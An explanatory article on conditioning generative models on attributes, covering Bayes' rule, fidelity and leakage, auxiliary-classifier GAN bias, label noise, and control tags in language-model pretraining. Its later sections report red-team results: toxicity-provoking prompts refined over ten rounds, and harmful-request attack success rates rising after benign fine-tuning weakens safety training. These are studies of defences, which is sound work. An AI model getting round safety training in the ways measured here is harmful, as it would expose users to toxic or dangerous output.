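# Conditioning generative models on chosen attributes, and how reliable the conditioned samples are

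## What it means to condition a generative model on an attribute

A generative model is a computer program that learns from examples, such as photographs, sentences or molecules, and then produces new examples of the same kind. Chatbots and image generators are generative models. Most users want a particular kind of output, such as a photo of someone blond, a favourable film review, a molecule that dissolves in water, or the answer that a 70-year-old would give to a survey question. Each request specifies a value for an attribute, which is a property of a sample that somebody could label. The requested value, such as "blond", is the condition.

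Conditioning a generative model on an attribute means drawing samples that are meant to have that attribute, such as images of people with blond hair. It is often easy to see whether one sample has blond hair, but harder to tell whether a thousand samples are right as a group, because they should vary in age, sex, clothing and other features in the same way that blond people do. Defining this requirement precisely requires some probability.

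### The distribution that a request picks out

Let x stand for one sample, such as a single face photo, and p(x) for the probability of drawing it from the whole population of photos. A generative model approximates p(x): after training, faces that are common in the data should come out often and rare ones rarely. Let a stand for the condition. The conditional distribution p(x|a), read "the probability of x given a", covers only the samples that have the attribute. Bayes' rule ties it to p(x):

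p(x|a) = p(x) · p(a|x) / p(a)

The factor p(a|x) is the probability that sample x has the attribute. For hair colour in a clear photo, it is near 0 or 1; for positive sentiment in a lukewarm review, it might be 0.6. The denominator p(a) is the share of all samples that have the attribute. It is the same for every x, and dividing by it makes the probabilities p(x|a) add up to one.

Suppose a collection holds 1,000 face photos, divided like this:

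| | Blond | Not blond | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 180 | 320 | 500 |
| Men | 20 | 480 | 500 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Half the photos show men, 4% of the men are blond, and 20% of all the people are blond. By Bayes' rule, the share of blond people who are men is 0.5 × 0.04 / 0.2 = 0.1, so a correct sampler conditioned on "blond" produces men 10% of the time.

These round numbers are invented, but the widely used CelebA dataset looks similar. It has more than 200,000 celebrity photos, each with 40 yes-or-no labels. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) built a test for image classifiers from the hair-colour and gender labels. *ExMap* (2024) counts 22,880 blond women and 1,387 blond men among the 162,770 training photos. Men make up 41.9% of the people in the training photos but 5.7% of the blond people.

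Bayes' rule also gives a way to sample from p(x|a). If we draw samples from p(x) and keep each one with probability p(a|x), the samples we keep follow p(x|a). This is called rejection sampling, and *CausalGAN* (Kocaoglu, Snyder and colleagues, 2017) uses it to condition a face generator. When the attribute is rare, the method discards most of its samples. In the invented collection, it keeps one draw in five for blond hair and one in fifty for a blond man. In CelebA, it keeps about one in 117 for a blond man. *Directly Training Joint Energy-Based Models for Conditional Synthesis and Calibrated Prediction* (Kelly, Zemel and Grathwohl, 2021) points out that if a combination of attributes is rare or missing from the training data, the sampler may never produce a candidate worth keeping. Most systems therefore feed the condition to the model itself or steer the sampling towards it, which takes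 far less computation but no longer guarantees that the output follows p(x|a).

### How the main kinds of model produce a sample

An autoregressive language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of each token given the tokens before it: p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂|x₁) · p(x₃|x₁, x₂) and so on. At each step, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the program draws one token from those probabilities and adds it to the end of the text, leaving earlier tokens unchanged. The longer text is the input for the next step. The condition is usually text placed at the start, such as an instruction or a label, so every later step depends on it.

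A generative adversarial network, or GAN, makes an image in a single pass through a network called the generator, which takes a list of random numbers as input. During training, a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell generated images from real ones, and training adjusts the generator to make that harder. A conditional GAN also gives the generator a label. Kocaoglu and colleagues prove that the best possible generator for their training objective samples from p(x|a). They also describe how training can miss that optimum. The generator may produce only a few typical faces for a label, or even the same face whenever "eyeglasses" is switched on.

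A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it over many steps. In the notation of *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), training mixes a clean image x₀ with Gaussian noise ε to get xₜ = √αₜ · x₀ + √(1 − αₜ) · ε, where αₜ falls from 1 towards 0 as the step number t grows. The network learns to predict ε from the noisy image, the step number and, in a conditional model, the attribute. To sample, the program starts with noise and repeatedly uses the network's prediction to compute a slightly cleaner image, until no noise remains. Early samplers needed around 1,000 steps. According to *How I Met Your Bias* (Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues, 2025), a later one can use as few as 20 without losing much quality.

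### Adherence, distributional fidelity and leakage

Conditioned samples are judged on three separate criteria. Adherence is the share of samples that have the requested attribute. Distributional fidelity is how closely the samples as a whole match p(x|a), in variety as well as in the attribute. Leakage is an unwanted change in a feature other than the requested one. For models that learn from tagged data, leakage also means a tagged behaviour appearing without its tag.

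Adherence scores should be compared with a baseline. A model that ignored the word "blond" and reproduced the 1,000 photos would still score 20%, because a fifth of them show blond hair.

A generator that produces only blond women when conditioned on "blond" has 100% adherence but poor fidelity, because men should make up 10% of its output. The fault isn't visible in any single image, and detecting it takes a fair number of samples. A correct sampler also produces no men in about 35% of batches of ten (0.9¹⁰), but in only about 0.5% of batches of fifty. Checking the share of men is not enough on its own, since a generator could get it exactly right by repeating one man's face and nine women's.

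Researchers have long measured more than adherence. *On the Evaluation of Conditional GANs* (2019) separates visual quality, consistency with the condition, and diversity among the samples for one condition. *Consistency-diversity-realism Pareto fronts of conditional image generative models* (2024) computes similar quantities for each prompt. Diversity is close to fidelity but weaker, because diversity metrics check whether the output covers the kinds of image in the data, and a model can cover them all in the wrong proportions. Zhang, Lin and colleagues explain this in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (2025). They trained image models on CelebA without any condition, labelled the output with a classifier, and compared the share of each attribute with its share in held-out photos. The average gap fell to 0.71 percentage points for clear-cut attributes and 3.25 for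 attributes that lie on a spectrum, though classifier errors probably account for some of the larger figure. So some error in the proportions exists even without conditioning.

The proportions can also change with the sampler settings after training. Roos and colleagues trained a diffusion model on digit images, 90% of which had a background colour assigned to that digit. When they requested digits, the same model produced the assigned colour in less than 90% of images with few sampling steps and in more than 90% with many. In Stable Diffusion, a public text-to-image model, they found that the share of "lawyer" portraits fitting the gender stereotype ranged from 94.9% to 98.7% depending on the number of steps. A fidelity figure therefore applies to a model with particular sampler settings. Some settings deliberately change the target distribution. For example, guidance, a common way to strengthen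 a condition, targets a distribution that gives p(a|x) extra weight.

Fidelity also depends on which population p(x|a) describes. A generator that reproduced CelebA perfectly would make 5.7% of its blond people men, but that figure describes celebrity photos and is no guide to the general population. Roos and colleagues reasonably object to calling a model's bias "amplified" based on real-world statistics, because the comparison cannot show whether the model exaggerated its training data or copied it. They cite work by Seshadri and colleagues, who compared Stable Diffusion with its training data and traced much of the apparent exaggeration to differences between the detailed training captions and the short, gender-neutral test prompts. Some exaggeration remained after they corrected for this.

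### Selecting the blond photos or changing the hair

Leakage is harder to define than adherence or fidelity, because whether a change is unwanted depends on what the user meant. Someone who asks for "blond" may want a sample from the blond photos, 10% of which show men. Or they may want to change only the hair and keep everything else the same. If all 1,000 photos were edited this way, 50% of the resulting blond people would be men.

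Conditioning on blond hair means selecting the photos that already show it, whereas changing the hair is an intervention, which the literature on causality writes as do(blond). *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey of the field, sets out the formal difference: once somebody fixes a variable from outside, it no longer depends on the things that normally influence it. Blond hair in a found photo is therefore evidence about who is in the photo, but hair that somebody has made blond with dye or an image editor is not. A drop in the share of men from 50% to 10% is correct for a sampler of p(x|a), but it is leakage in a tool meant to change only the hair.

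Kocaoglu and colleagues worked through several such cases in CelebA. Men are 42% of the people in their data and practically 100% of those with a mustache, but under do(mustache) their share should stay at 42%. Similarly, smiling people are 48% of the data and 76% of those whose mouth is slightly open, but intervening to open the mouth should leave their share at 48%. These percentages come from the data and the theory. The evidence from generated images is rows of about ten faces, in which women with mustaches do appear under the intervention although the training set contains none. The model can evidently produce both conditional and interventional samples, but ten faces are too few to confirm a percentage.

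A table of photos is not enough to determine what an intervention should do. The 50% above also depends on the assumption that changing someone's hair colour does not change their sex. Such assumptions matter more for attributes that affect others, because changing only the chosen attribute is then not enough. If sex influences facial hair, for example, then turning a man into a woman should also remove the mustache, and a generator that keeps it has made a mistake. Kocaoglu and colleagues note that a wrong assumption about what causes what can make the interventional distributions wrong even when the conditional ones are correct.

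Users often want an intervention. *REALEDIT* (2025) collects more than 57,000 photo edits that people requested on two Reddit forums, and finds that existing editing models struggle with seemingly simple requests of this kind. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) classifies 2.1 million conversations with Google's image models and includes a category for modifying an existing picture, with "make the shirt blue" among its examples. Ordinary conditional training instead teaches a model to match photos labelled "blond", nine in ten of which show women in the invented collection. A model that makes a man look more feminine when it turns his hair blond has learned that correlation.

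Editing one attribute of a medical image can also make it look like a different patient's. In *When the Edit Changes the Patient*, Posada, Karbole and colleagues (2026) edited retinal scans to show the same eye with different signs of macular degeneration, a disease of the retina. Three editing methods achieved similar realism and similar success with the requested change. Four clinically trained readers then judged whether pairs of scans came from one eye. One method adds noise to the original scan and regenerates it under the new description. When this method was tuned only for realism and editing success, the readers more often saw two different eyes. For the other two methods, they did about as well as with real pairs. The method trained on real scans of the same patient at different times preserved identity best overall. The evidence for similar editing success is weaker than the evidence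 about identity, because part of it relies on a disease-stage classifier with an F1 score of only 0.57, where 1 is perfect.

An editor can also avoid leakage by leaving the image unchanged. *Localize, Don't Beautify* (2026) tested commercial image editors on previews of cosmetic surgery. FLUX 3 scored highest, at 0.862, for keeping the person recognisable, but when asked for a facelift it mostly returned the photo unchanged, with a median change in the target region of 0.9, compared with 5.0 to 6.8 for three competitors. *ACEdit* (2026) guards against this by scoring preservation and instruction-following separately after ten successive edits, so that skipping some edits gives an editor no advantage. In *MIEScore* (2026), human raters also give 12 editing models separate scores for visual quality, instruction-following and attribute preservation.

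### Which test matters to whom

An illustrator who generates twenty pictures and keeps one may need only adherence, which determines how many she throws away. If the pictures never show a blond man, she may not notice, or she can ask for one. Someone retouching a photo, or a doctor showing a patient how a disease might progress, also needs low leakage, because a convincing picture of the wrong person is useless to them.

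A survey simulator, a language model that stands in for a group of respondents, must reproduce the whole distribution of their answers. Suppose 60% of 70-year-olds favour some policy and the model, conditioned on age 70, answers "yes" every time. Each answer is plausible for a 70-year-old, but the simulated survey shows 100% support instead of 60%.

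## Training a model on labelled attributes

The most direct way to build a sampler for p(x|a) is to train the model on samples labelled with their attribute values. During training, the network receives the label as an additional input. Afterwards, the user supplies a label and the network produces a sample for it.

### Why labelled pairs lead to p(x|a)

Let q(x|a) be the probability that the model assigns to sample x when its input label is a. Maximum-likelihood training adjusts the network to make the average of log q(x|a) over the labelled pairs as high as possible. For a single label, with plenty of data, that average is

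Σₓ p(x|a) log q(x|a) = −H − KL(p(x|a) ‖ q(x|a))

H is the entropy of the real samples with that label, which measures their variety and does not depend on the model. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The model therefore scores highest when q(x|a) equals p(x|a).

In the invented collection of 1,000 photos, 20 of the 200 photos labelled blond show men. Suppose a model generates men in 1% of its blond samples instead of 10% and is otherwise correct. Its total log-likelihood is about 17 higher than a correct model's on the photos of women and about 46 lower on the photos of men. If it never generated blond men, the likelihood of the data would be zero. Maximum likelihood therefore penalises a missing group heavily, provided the label has enough examples. Errors on a rare label affect the total much less, and a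 combination of attributes that never occurs in the data does not affect it.

Autoregressive language models are trained to maximise this likelihood directly. Conditional diffusion models are trained to predict noise, and an ideal sampler using the predictions with the smallest average squared error would draw samples from p(x|a). A conditional GAN computes no likelihood, but with an ideal discriminator, its training reduces a different divergence, between the distributions of real and generated image-label pairs, which is also zero only when the distributions match.

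### How the label enters the network

A network works on numbers, so the label has to become a list of numbers. For ten digit classes, the usual choice is a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the entry for the requested digit and a 0 in the other nine. Attributes that can occur together, such as CelebA's 40, get one yes-or-no entry each. Many networks instead look the label up in a table of vectors, called embeddings, which training adjusts along with the rest of the network.

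Mirza and Osindero (2014) introduced the conditional GAN in *Conditional Generative Adversarial Nets*, using the simplest conditioning method, concatenation. Their generator produced images of handwritten digits. One layer turned 100 random numbers into 200 values, another turned the ten-entry label into 1,000, and the network joined the two lists before computing the image's 784 pixels. The discriminator received the label too, since it couldn't otherwise have penalised a convincing 3 generated for the label 7. The samples matched their labels, but the model's estimated log-likelihood on test digits was 132, well below the 225 of an unconditional GAN. Mirza and Osindero called their results "extremely preliminary".

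Later image generators often put the label into their normalisation layers. Such a layer rescales each internal feature h to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across a batch of images. The conditional version then computes sₐ · h + bₐ, where the scale sₐ and the shift bₐ depend on the label. Each of these layers can amplify or suppress features to suit the label, so the network does not have to carry the label forward from its input. *Conditional GANs with Auxiliary Discriminative Classifier* (Hou, Cao and colleagues, 2022) describes this as the common technique for conditional generators.

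The discriminator can also be conditioned in several ways, which Bourou, Mezger and Genovesio (2024) review in *GANs Conditioning Methods*. One is concatenation. Another is the projection discriminator, which multiplies the label's embedding with the image's feature vector, entry by entry, and adds the sum of the products to its real-or-fake score, so that the score rises when image and label fit together. A third is to make the discriminator predict the label, which has a less obvious effect on the samples.

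The same idea works for variational autoencoders, in which an encoder compresses an image into a short random code and a decoder rebuilds the image from it. The conditional version, from 2015, also takes the label as input, so a user can choose the attribute and draw the code at random. CelebA, a dataset of labelled faces, became a standard test for all these models. A language model needs no special input for the label, which can be a tag in the training text.

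### The auxiliary classifier GAN

Odena, Olah and Shlens (2016), in *Conditional Image Synthesis with Auxiliary Classifier GANs*, gave the discriminator two outputs. One estimates whether an image is real and the other, an attribute classifier, estimates its class. Two quantities measure how well it does:

L_S = E[log P(real | real image)] + E[log P(fake | generated image)]

L_C = E[log P(true class | real image)] + E[log P(requested class | generated image)]

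E stands for an average over images. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise L_S + L_C and the generator to raise L_C − L_S. The generator therefore scores higher when its images pass as real and when the classifier recognises their requested class.

Odena and colleagues trained 100 of these models, each on ten of the 1,000 classes in the photo collection ImageNet. A separate image classifier recognised the requested class in 10.1% of the generated images, compared with 81% of real images at the same resolution. To measure variety, the researchers scored the similarity of pairs of images from the same class on a scale from 0 to 1. Generated pairs averaged 0.18 and real pairs 0.05. The abstract says that 84.7% of the classes have diversity comparable to real data, but this standard is low, because a class meets it if its samples are more varied than the least varied class in ImageNet.

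Three years later, Gong, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Twin Auxiliary Classifiers GAN*, traced the lack of variety to the loss itself. Let Q be the distribution of generated images together with their requested labels, and C(a|x) the classifier's probability for label a given image x. The part of the loss that pushes the generator towards recognisable images splits into two pieces:

−E_Q[log C(a|x)] = KL(Q(a|x) ‖ C(a|x)) + H_Q(a|x)

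The KL term is zero when, for each generated image, the distribution of requested labels matches the classifier's prediction. The conditional entropy, H_Q(a|x), is the uncertainty about the requested label that remains once the image is known. A generator meant to sample from p(x|a) should be trained to reduce only the KL term. The auxiliary classifier GAN reduces the sum of the two, so it also pushes this uncertainty towards zero, even where real images are ambiguous. To correct this, the loss would need a further term, −H_Q(a|x), which Gong and colleagues found missing.

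Their theorem describes the extreme outcome. If the generated images, taken together without their labels, already match the real ones, the generator that minimises this part of the loss produces each image only under the label to which the classifier assigns the highest probability. For example, take a face with hair between blond and brown, which the classifier rates 60% likely to be blond. A correct generator would produce this face under "blond" 60% of the time and under "not blond" 40% of the time, for an average loss of 0.6 × 0.51 + 0.4 × 0.92 = 0.67, where 0.51 and 0.92 are the negative logarithms of the two probabilities. Producing it only under "blond" gives a loss of 0.51. The loss is a weighted average of two numbers, so it is always lowest when all the weight is on the smaller one. The borderline face therefore disappears from "not blond", and the images generated under each label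 all fall on that label's side of the classifier's decision boundary.

### How large the bias can be

Suppose each sample is a single number and there are two equally common classes. The first follows a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 1, written N(−1,1), and the second follows N(1,1). The best classifier puts its boundary at 0. In the true second class, 15.9% of samples lie below that boundary.

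When conditioned on the second class, the degenerate generator never produces that class's samples below 0. It instead produces the first class's samples above 0, which by symmetry are 15.9% of the first class. The output then has density φ(x − 1) + φ(x + 1) above 0 and zero below, where φ is the density of N(0,1). Its mean is about 1.17 instead of 1, and its standard deviation is about 0.80 instead of 1, so the classes look further apart and less varied than they are.

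The pooled output of both classes still has exactly the right distribution, so a test that ignores the labels can't detect the problem. Adherence is even higher than for a correct sampler. A classifier with its boundary at 0 assigns the requested class to 84.1% of a correct sampler's output and 100% of the degenerate generator's, so choosing between them by classifier accuracy would select the wrong one.

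Real training only approaches this extreme, because the real-or-fake part of the loss counteracts it. The balance depends on λ, the weight on the classification part. Gong and colleagues showed this with two groups of digits. Group A was half 0s and half 1s, and group B was half 0s and half 2s, so a correct generator should produce 0s half the time for either group. As they raised λ from 0.5 to 3, the auxiliary classifier GAN produced fewer 0s, the only digit that does not identify its group. The pooled output was also wrong, although the theorem assumes it is correct.

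### Two repairs

Gong and colleagues add a second classifier, the "twin", and train it only on generated images to predict the labels requested for them. They train the generator to make those labels hard for the twin to predict. When the twin is optimal, the average log-probability it assigns to the requested labels equals −H_Q(a|x), so adding this average to the generator's loss supplies the missing term.

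On CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in 100 classes, the twin version lowered the auxiliary classifier GAN's Fréchet inception distance (FID) from 82.45 to 7.22. FID compares real and generated images using features that a pre-trained network extracts from them, and lower is better. This comparison overstates the twin version's advantage, because it sets λ to 1 for both models and the auxiliary classifier GAN needs a much smaller value to work well. When Hou and colleagues used the best λ for the auxiliary classifier GAN, 0.2, and kept λ at 1 for the twin version, the auxiliary classifier GAN scored 11.24 and the twin version 10.38.

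Hou and colleagues also prove that, with ideal classifiers, the twin's classification loss still contains −KL(Q(x) ‖ P(x)), where P(x) is the distribution of real images. This term lowers the generator's loss as its pooled images move away from the real ones, so the real-or-fake discriminator has to counteract it. Their fix is a "discriminative" classifier with two outputs per class, such as "real cat" and "generated cat". The generator learns to raise the first and lower the second. At the optimum, the ratio of the two outputs equals how many times more often an image occurs with that label in the real data than in the generated data. The classification loss then becomes a single divergence between real and generated image-label pairs, which is zero only when their distributions match.

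The table shows Hou and colleagues' FID results, computed separately for each class and then averaged. This per-class average is sensitive to both wrong labels and lost variety.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary classifier | 57.67 | 83.06 | 99.04 |
| Twin classifier | 56.67 | 79.59 | 95.48 |
| Discriminative classifier | 40.45 | 49.24 | 63.05 |
| Projection discriminator | 48.90 | 51.15 | 66.23 |

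Here the twin classifier barely helps, while the discriminative classifier makes a large difference. The projection discriminator does nearly as well on two of the three datasets without an auxiliary classifier. Much of the gain may therefore come from avoiding the faulty loss.

The size of the twin's benefit depends on the setup. Using another codebase on CIFAR-100, Hou and colleagues measured per-class distances of 168.87 for the auxiliary classifier, 134.75 for the twin and 103.78 for the discriminative classifier. Recall, roughly the share of real images that resemble something the generator can produce, was 0.36, 0.60 and 0.70 respectively. The auxiliary classifier GAN had the lowest recall but the highest precision, the share of generated images that resemble real ones. This fits the theorem well, since a generator that avoids borderline cases produces typical images and leaves out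 the rest.

However, the twin version became unstable on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, so Hou and colleagues had to report its best result from before it broke down. Bourou and colleagues cite later work showing that the twin version can still end in a degenerate solution. On ImageNet with large training batches, the discriminative classifier also did worse than BigGAN, which uses a projection discriminator. Its FID was 9.46, compared with 7.89 for BigGAN after the same number of steps, though this came from a single run without tuning.

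### What wrong labels do

All these methods learn the distribution of samples that carry a label, which equals p(x|a) only if the labels are correct. The difference can be large for rare attributes. For example, if 200 of 10,000 photos (2%) have an attribute, an automatic labeller that detects 95% of them labels 190 correctly. If it also wrongly labels 1% of the other 9,800 photos, it adds 98 false labels, so about 34% of the 288 labelled photos lack the attribute. A model that learns this data perfectly will omit the attribute in about 34% of the samples conditioned on it, and training on more photos from the same labeller won't help. If 20% of the photos had the attribute, the figure would be only about 4% with the same labeller.

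Na, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Label-Noise Robust Diffusion Models*, prove the corresponding result for diffusion models. If ã is the recorded label and a the true one, ordinary training converges to

p(x|ã) = Σₐ p(a|ã) · p(x|a)

This is a mixture of the true classes, weighted by how often each one occurs among examples with the recorded label. The formula assumes that labelling errors depend only on the true class. Real labellers also make more mistakes on examples that resemble another class, such as light brown hair labelled "blond". With such errors, 34% of samples would still be wrong, but many of them would look close to the requested class.

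To measure the effect, Na and colleagues changed 40% of the labels in CIFAR-10 to a random other class. The FID of the pooled images rose only from 1.92 to 2.07, while the per-class FID rose from 10.23 to 30.45. A classifier trained on the generated images and tested on real ones was 47.2% accurate, down from 77.7% with the original labels. The generated images looked about as good as before but often belonged to the wrong class.

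Their remedy estimates the probability of each true class, given the recorded label and the noisy image. During training, it weights the network's predictions for all classes by these probabilities and fits the combination to the data, so that each prediction comes to represent one clean class. This lowered the per-class distance from 30.45 to 15.92, still well above the 10.23 reached with clean labels. With a million clothing photos from the web, whose labels are about 62% accurate, the corresponding classifier accuracy rose only from 46.5% to 47.8%.

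The method also assumes that a recorded label is reasonably likely to be correct. Chen, Dobbie and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Learning of Diffusion Models with Extremely Noisy Conditions*, tested it on four groups of artificial points and found no improvement over ordinary training at 80% label noise. Their alternative gradually replaces the recorded labels with the network's own estimates. Networks tend to fit consistent labels before they memorise wrong ones, and the alternative relies on this, so training of the estimates has to stop early. At 80% noise, it reduced the average error on the points.

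### What happens as the number of concepts grows

A model trained with correct labels and a sound loss may still fail if it has to handle many attributes. Odena and colleagues kept their model and its training time fixed and varied only the number of classes, from 10 to 100. As the number rose, the images within each class quickly became more alike, until the generator collapsed to a few outputs. They therefore divided ImageNet among 100 models. They had no well-supported explanation for the collapse, but a larger network helped.

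Ismail, Adebayo and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Generative Models*, ran a broader comparison on CelebA. They generated images from random noise and, for each attribute, kept 1,000 cases where a classifier did not detect it. They then switched the attribute on and counted how often the classifier detected it in the new image. This is a harder test than adherence because it excludes images that would have shown the attribute anyway. The table gives the average success rates in per cent.

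| Model | 8 balanced attributes | All 40 attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional GAN | 8.7 | 2.9 |
| Auxiliary classifier GAN | 9.2 | 1.2 |
| Concept bottleneck GAN | 25.6 | 23.1 |
| Diffusion, classifier-free guidance | 7.2 | 5.1 |
| Diffusion, classifier guidance | 6.8 | 5.4 |
| Concept bottleneck diffusion | 13.8 | 12.6 |
| Conditional variational autoencoder | 5.9 | 5.3 |
| Concept bottleneck autoencoder | 16.3 | 15.5 |

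Ismail and colleagues conclude that ordinary conditioning degrades dramatically as concepts are added. Their results support this for the two GANs, but the other baselines fall only slightly, by less than the variation between repeated runs. The smaller set contained the eight most evenly balanced attributes in CelebA, while the full set includes rare ones, so the drop could come from the imbalance as much as from the number of attributes. The experiment by Odena and colleagues better isolates the effect of the number of classes, but it covers only one early GAN.

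A concept bottleneck model represents the attributes in one layer of the network. For each attribute i, this layer estimates the probability cᵢ that the image being generated will show it. The layer also computes two vectors for each attribute, wᵢ⁺ for "present" and wᵢ⁻ for "absent", and passes on the mixture cᵢwᵢ⁺ + (1 − cᵢ)wᵢ⁻. An extra vector represents everything the named attributes do not cover, such as the background. To request an attribute, the user sets cᵢ to 1, replacing the layer's estimate.

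Training adds two losses to the model's usual one. A concept loss compares the estimated probabilities with the labels. An orthogonality loss keeps the extra vector from pointing in the same direction as the attribute vectors. Without it, information about hair colour could pass through the extra vector, and overriding the hair-colour probability would have little effect.

The design gives better control in every comparison in the table, but even the best model succeeds only about a quarter of the time. The images produced by overriding cᵢ also may not follow p(x|a). An override is closer to an intervention than to selecting photos that already have the attribute, and none of the three losses compares the images produced after an override with real images that have the attribute.

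## Tagging the training text of language models

A control tag is a token or short text that marks an attribute in a language model's training text. If documents start with a tag c, the model learns to predict each later token from both the tag and the text before that token. Maximum-likelihood training pushes the model's distribution towards p(x|c), as it does for labelled images. The user requests the attribute by putting the tag at the start of the prompt.

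### Good and bad tokens

Keskar and colleagues used this idea in 2019 to build a language model called CTRL. They put "control codes", such as the source of a document, in front of the training text, so users could choose a kind of text by starting the prompt with a code. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) credits CTRL with introducing conditional language models, although a few researchers had been tagging text in similar ways since 2017.

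Web documents come with a source, but their offensive sentences aren't labeled. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used a classifier to label them. They scored each sentence in the training documents by the negative of its probability of being toxic, according to the classifier. They put a "good" token before each sentence that scored at or above a threshold and a "bad" token before the rest. After training, they generated text by starting with the good token. The model could therefore learn facts and grammar from offensive text without imitating it. Tagging individual sentences worked much better than tagging whole documents, presumably because a long page that contains one insult may be otherwise inoffensive.

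Korbak and colleagues trained a model with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens. They scored 4,096 samples with the same classifier that had tagged the training text, so the scores don't reflect any toxic text that it misses. The average toxicity probability was 0.0141 for an ordinary model's text and 0.0011 for the tagged model's text, about thirteen times lower. Toxic text that the classifier misses carries the good token in training, so the model learns to produce it, as with any wrong label.

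Korbak and colleagues also compared tagging with four other ways of using the scores, including filtering, which discards documents with low average scores. Tagging gave the best overall trade-off between avoiding unwanted text and keeping the model capable. The tagged model was slightly better than the ordinary one at predicting the last word of a passage, but worse on programming problems, where filtering matched or beat tagging. Its samples had a somewhat less varied vocabulary but did not collapse into repetition. The reduced variety may partly be correct behaviour, since p(x|good) leaves out some of the text in p(x).

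The good token did not make the model safe against hostile users. In a further test, another language model wrote prompts designed to provoke toxic replies and improved them over ten rounds. The tagged model's toxicity scores stayed up to ten times lower than the ordinary model's, but they rose with each round and had not levelled off by the last.

Tagging worked better when it began early in training. In a second task, the bad token marked sentences containing personal information such as email addresses. The unwanted-content score fell to 0.0013 with tags throughout training, compared with 0.0018 when Korbak and colleagues tagged only the second half of the training text and 0.0023 when they tagged only about the last tenth. All these figures come from a model that was small even in 2023, and they are mainly of historical interest. Korbak and colleagues note that the developers of a large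 system, Google's PaLM 2, soon used the method to reduce toxicity, adding control tokens to only a fraction of the training data.

### A tag for unsafe text only

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used a single tag, a token meaning "potentially unsafe content". They inserted it into every passage their classifiers flagged, at random positions amounting to 5% of the passage's length, and never into safe text. The model therefore learned to predict the token wherever unsafe text was likely, and they used this prediction to steer generation.

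Their method modifies beam search, which keeps several partial texts and extends each one with likely next tokens. For each extension, the program computes the model's probability that the next token is the unsafe tag. It discards the half of the extensions where that probability is highest, then keeps the most likely texts among the rest. The model's prediction of the tag thus serves as an attribute classifier for unfinished text. Because beam search looks for likely texts instead of drawing random samples, the output won't reproduce the variety of p(x|safe).

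Maini and colleagues measured how often harmful requests succeeded on models with 1.7 billion parameters. After safety training, nearly all attacks failed on every model. They then fine-tuned the models on harmless maths problems, which is known to weaken safety training. After this, attacks succeeded 38.8% of the time on the standard model and 8.4% of the time on the model with all their measures.

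The tag accounts for only part of that drop. Maini and colleagues also rewrote harmful web pages to explain the dangers, and added examples of refusals and moral lessons. These data changes alone lowered the rate to 20.0%, so the tag and the modified search together contributed about 12 points. Simply removing unsafe text and training only on the safest documents raised the rate to 43.8%.

About 30% of attacks succeeded on the model trained with the tag only during fine-tuning, compared with about 8% on the model trained with it from the start. This agrees with the earlier result on personal information, but the timing of the tag may explain only some of the gap, because the first model had standard pretraining, apparently without the rewritten pages and moral lessons.

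### Tagging documents with their source

Tags can also make training more efficient. In a method called MeCo, short for "metadata conditioning then cooldown", Gao and colleagues put each document's web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of its text for the first 90% of training. They left the domains out for the last 10%, the cooldown, so that the model would also work without them.

A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained with MeCo on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten tests of knowledge and reasoning. An ordinary model averaged 55.7% with the same amount of data and needed 240 billion tokens to match MeCo. The claim that MeCo needs 33% less data therefore rests on a difference of one percentage point between single training runs, and MeCo did worse than ordinary training on three of the ten tests. Similar gains at other model sizes and on two other datasets make the claim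 more convincing. The cooldown is essential, because a model that saw domains throughout training averaged 50.3% when tested without them.

The domains also give the user some control. Gao and colleagues asked the model common-sense questions without worked examples, starting each prompt with a real or invented web address. The model answered 60.9% correctly when the address was a trivia site's and 53.6% when it was that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Starting with Wikipedia's address made the generated text less toxic.

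The gain in efficiency did not depend on the names. When Gao and colleagues replaced each domain with a random string, the average was still 56.7%. The tag apparently helps by showing which documents belong together, and a meaningless string does that just as well. Random strings would presumably be less useful for control, since a user could not invent a fitting one.

### What tags cost a model used without them

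In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) looked for a hidden drawback of tagging by using artificial languages, where they knew exactly what each tag meant. Five levels of grammar rules generated every sentence, and each level had two alternative sets of rules, giving 2⁵ = 32 possible grammars. The tags showed which alternatives applied at none, one, three or all five levels. Half the training sentences carried these tags and half had neutral placeholders.

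At test time, Higuchi and colleagues gave the models the untagged beginnings of sentences and checked whether the completed sentences were grammatical. The table gives the percentage that were.

| Levels revealed by tags in training | 5 tokens given | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0 | 83.4 | 81.6 | 83.4 |
| One | 80.2 | 82.0 | 88.4 | 86.0 |
| Three | 7.2 | 88.4 | 87.8 | 85.6 |
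| Five | 0.0 | 74.0 | 83.0 | 82.4 |

Detailed tags made performance on short prompts much worse. A model trained without tags must infer the grammar from the first few words. When a tag identifies the grammar, the model gets less practice at this, and the untagged half of the training data did not make up for it. To check this, Higuchi and colleagues trained simple classifiers to identify the grammar from the network's internal values. After five tokens, the classifiers did no better than chance on the models trained with three or five levels of tags. After 50 or 100 tokens, most of the difference from the model trained without tags had disappeared.

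With prompts of 25 or 50 tokens, moderate tagging gave an advantage of about two to seven points. When the test sentences had no tags, the models had nearly the same average error in predicting the next token, so this common measure did not reflect either the harm or the benefit.

The result suggests some caution about MeCo, because most of its tests put five worked examples in the prompt, which gives the model plenty of text to recognise the kind of document from. However, Higuchi and colleagues did not test a cooldown, and real web text has many more clues than an artificial grammar. Their study shows how tags can do harm, but not how much they harm a full-size model.

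### Requesting a bad trait during training

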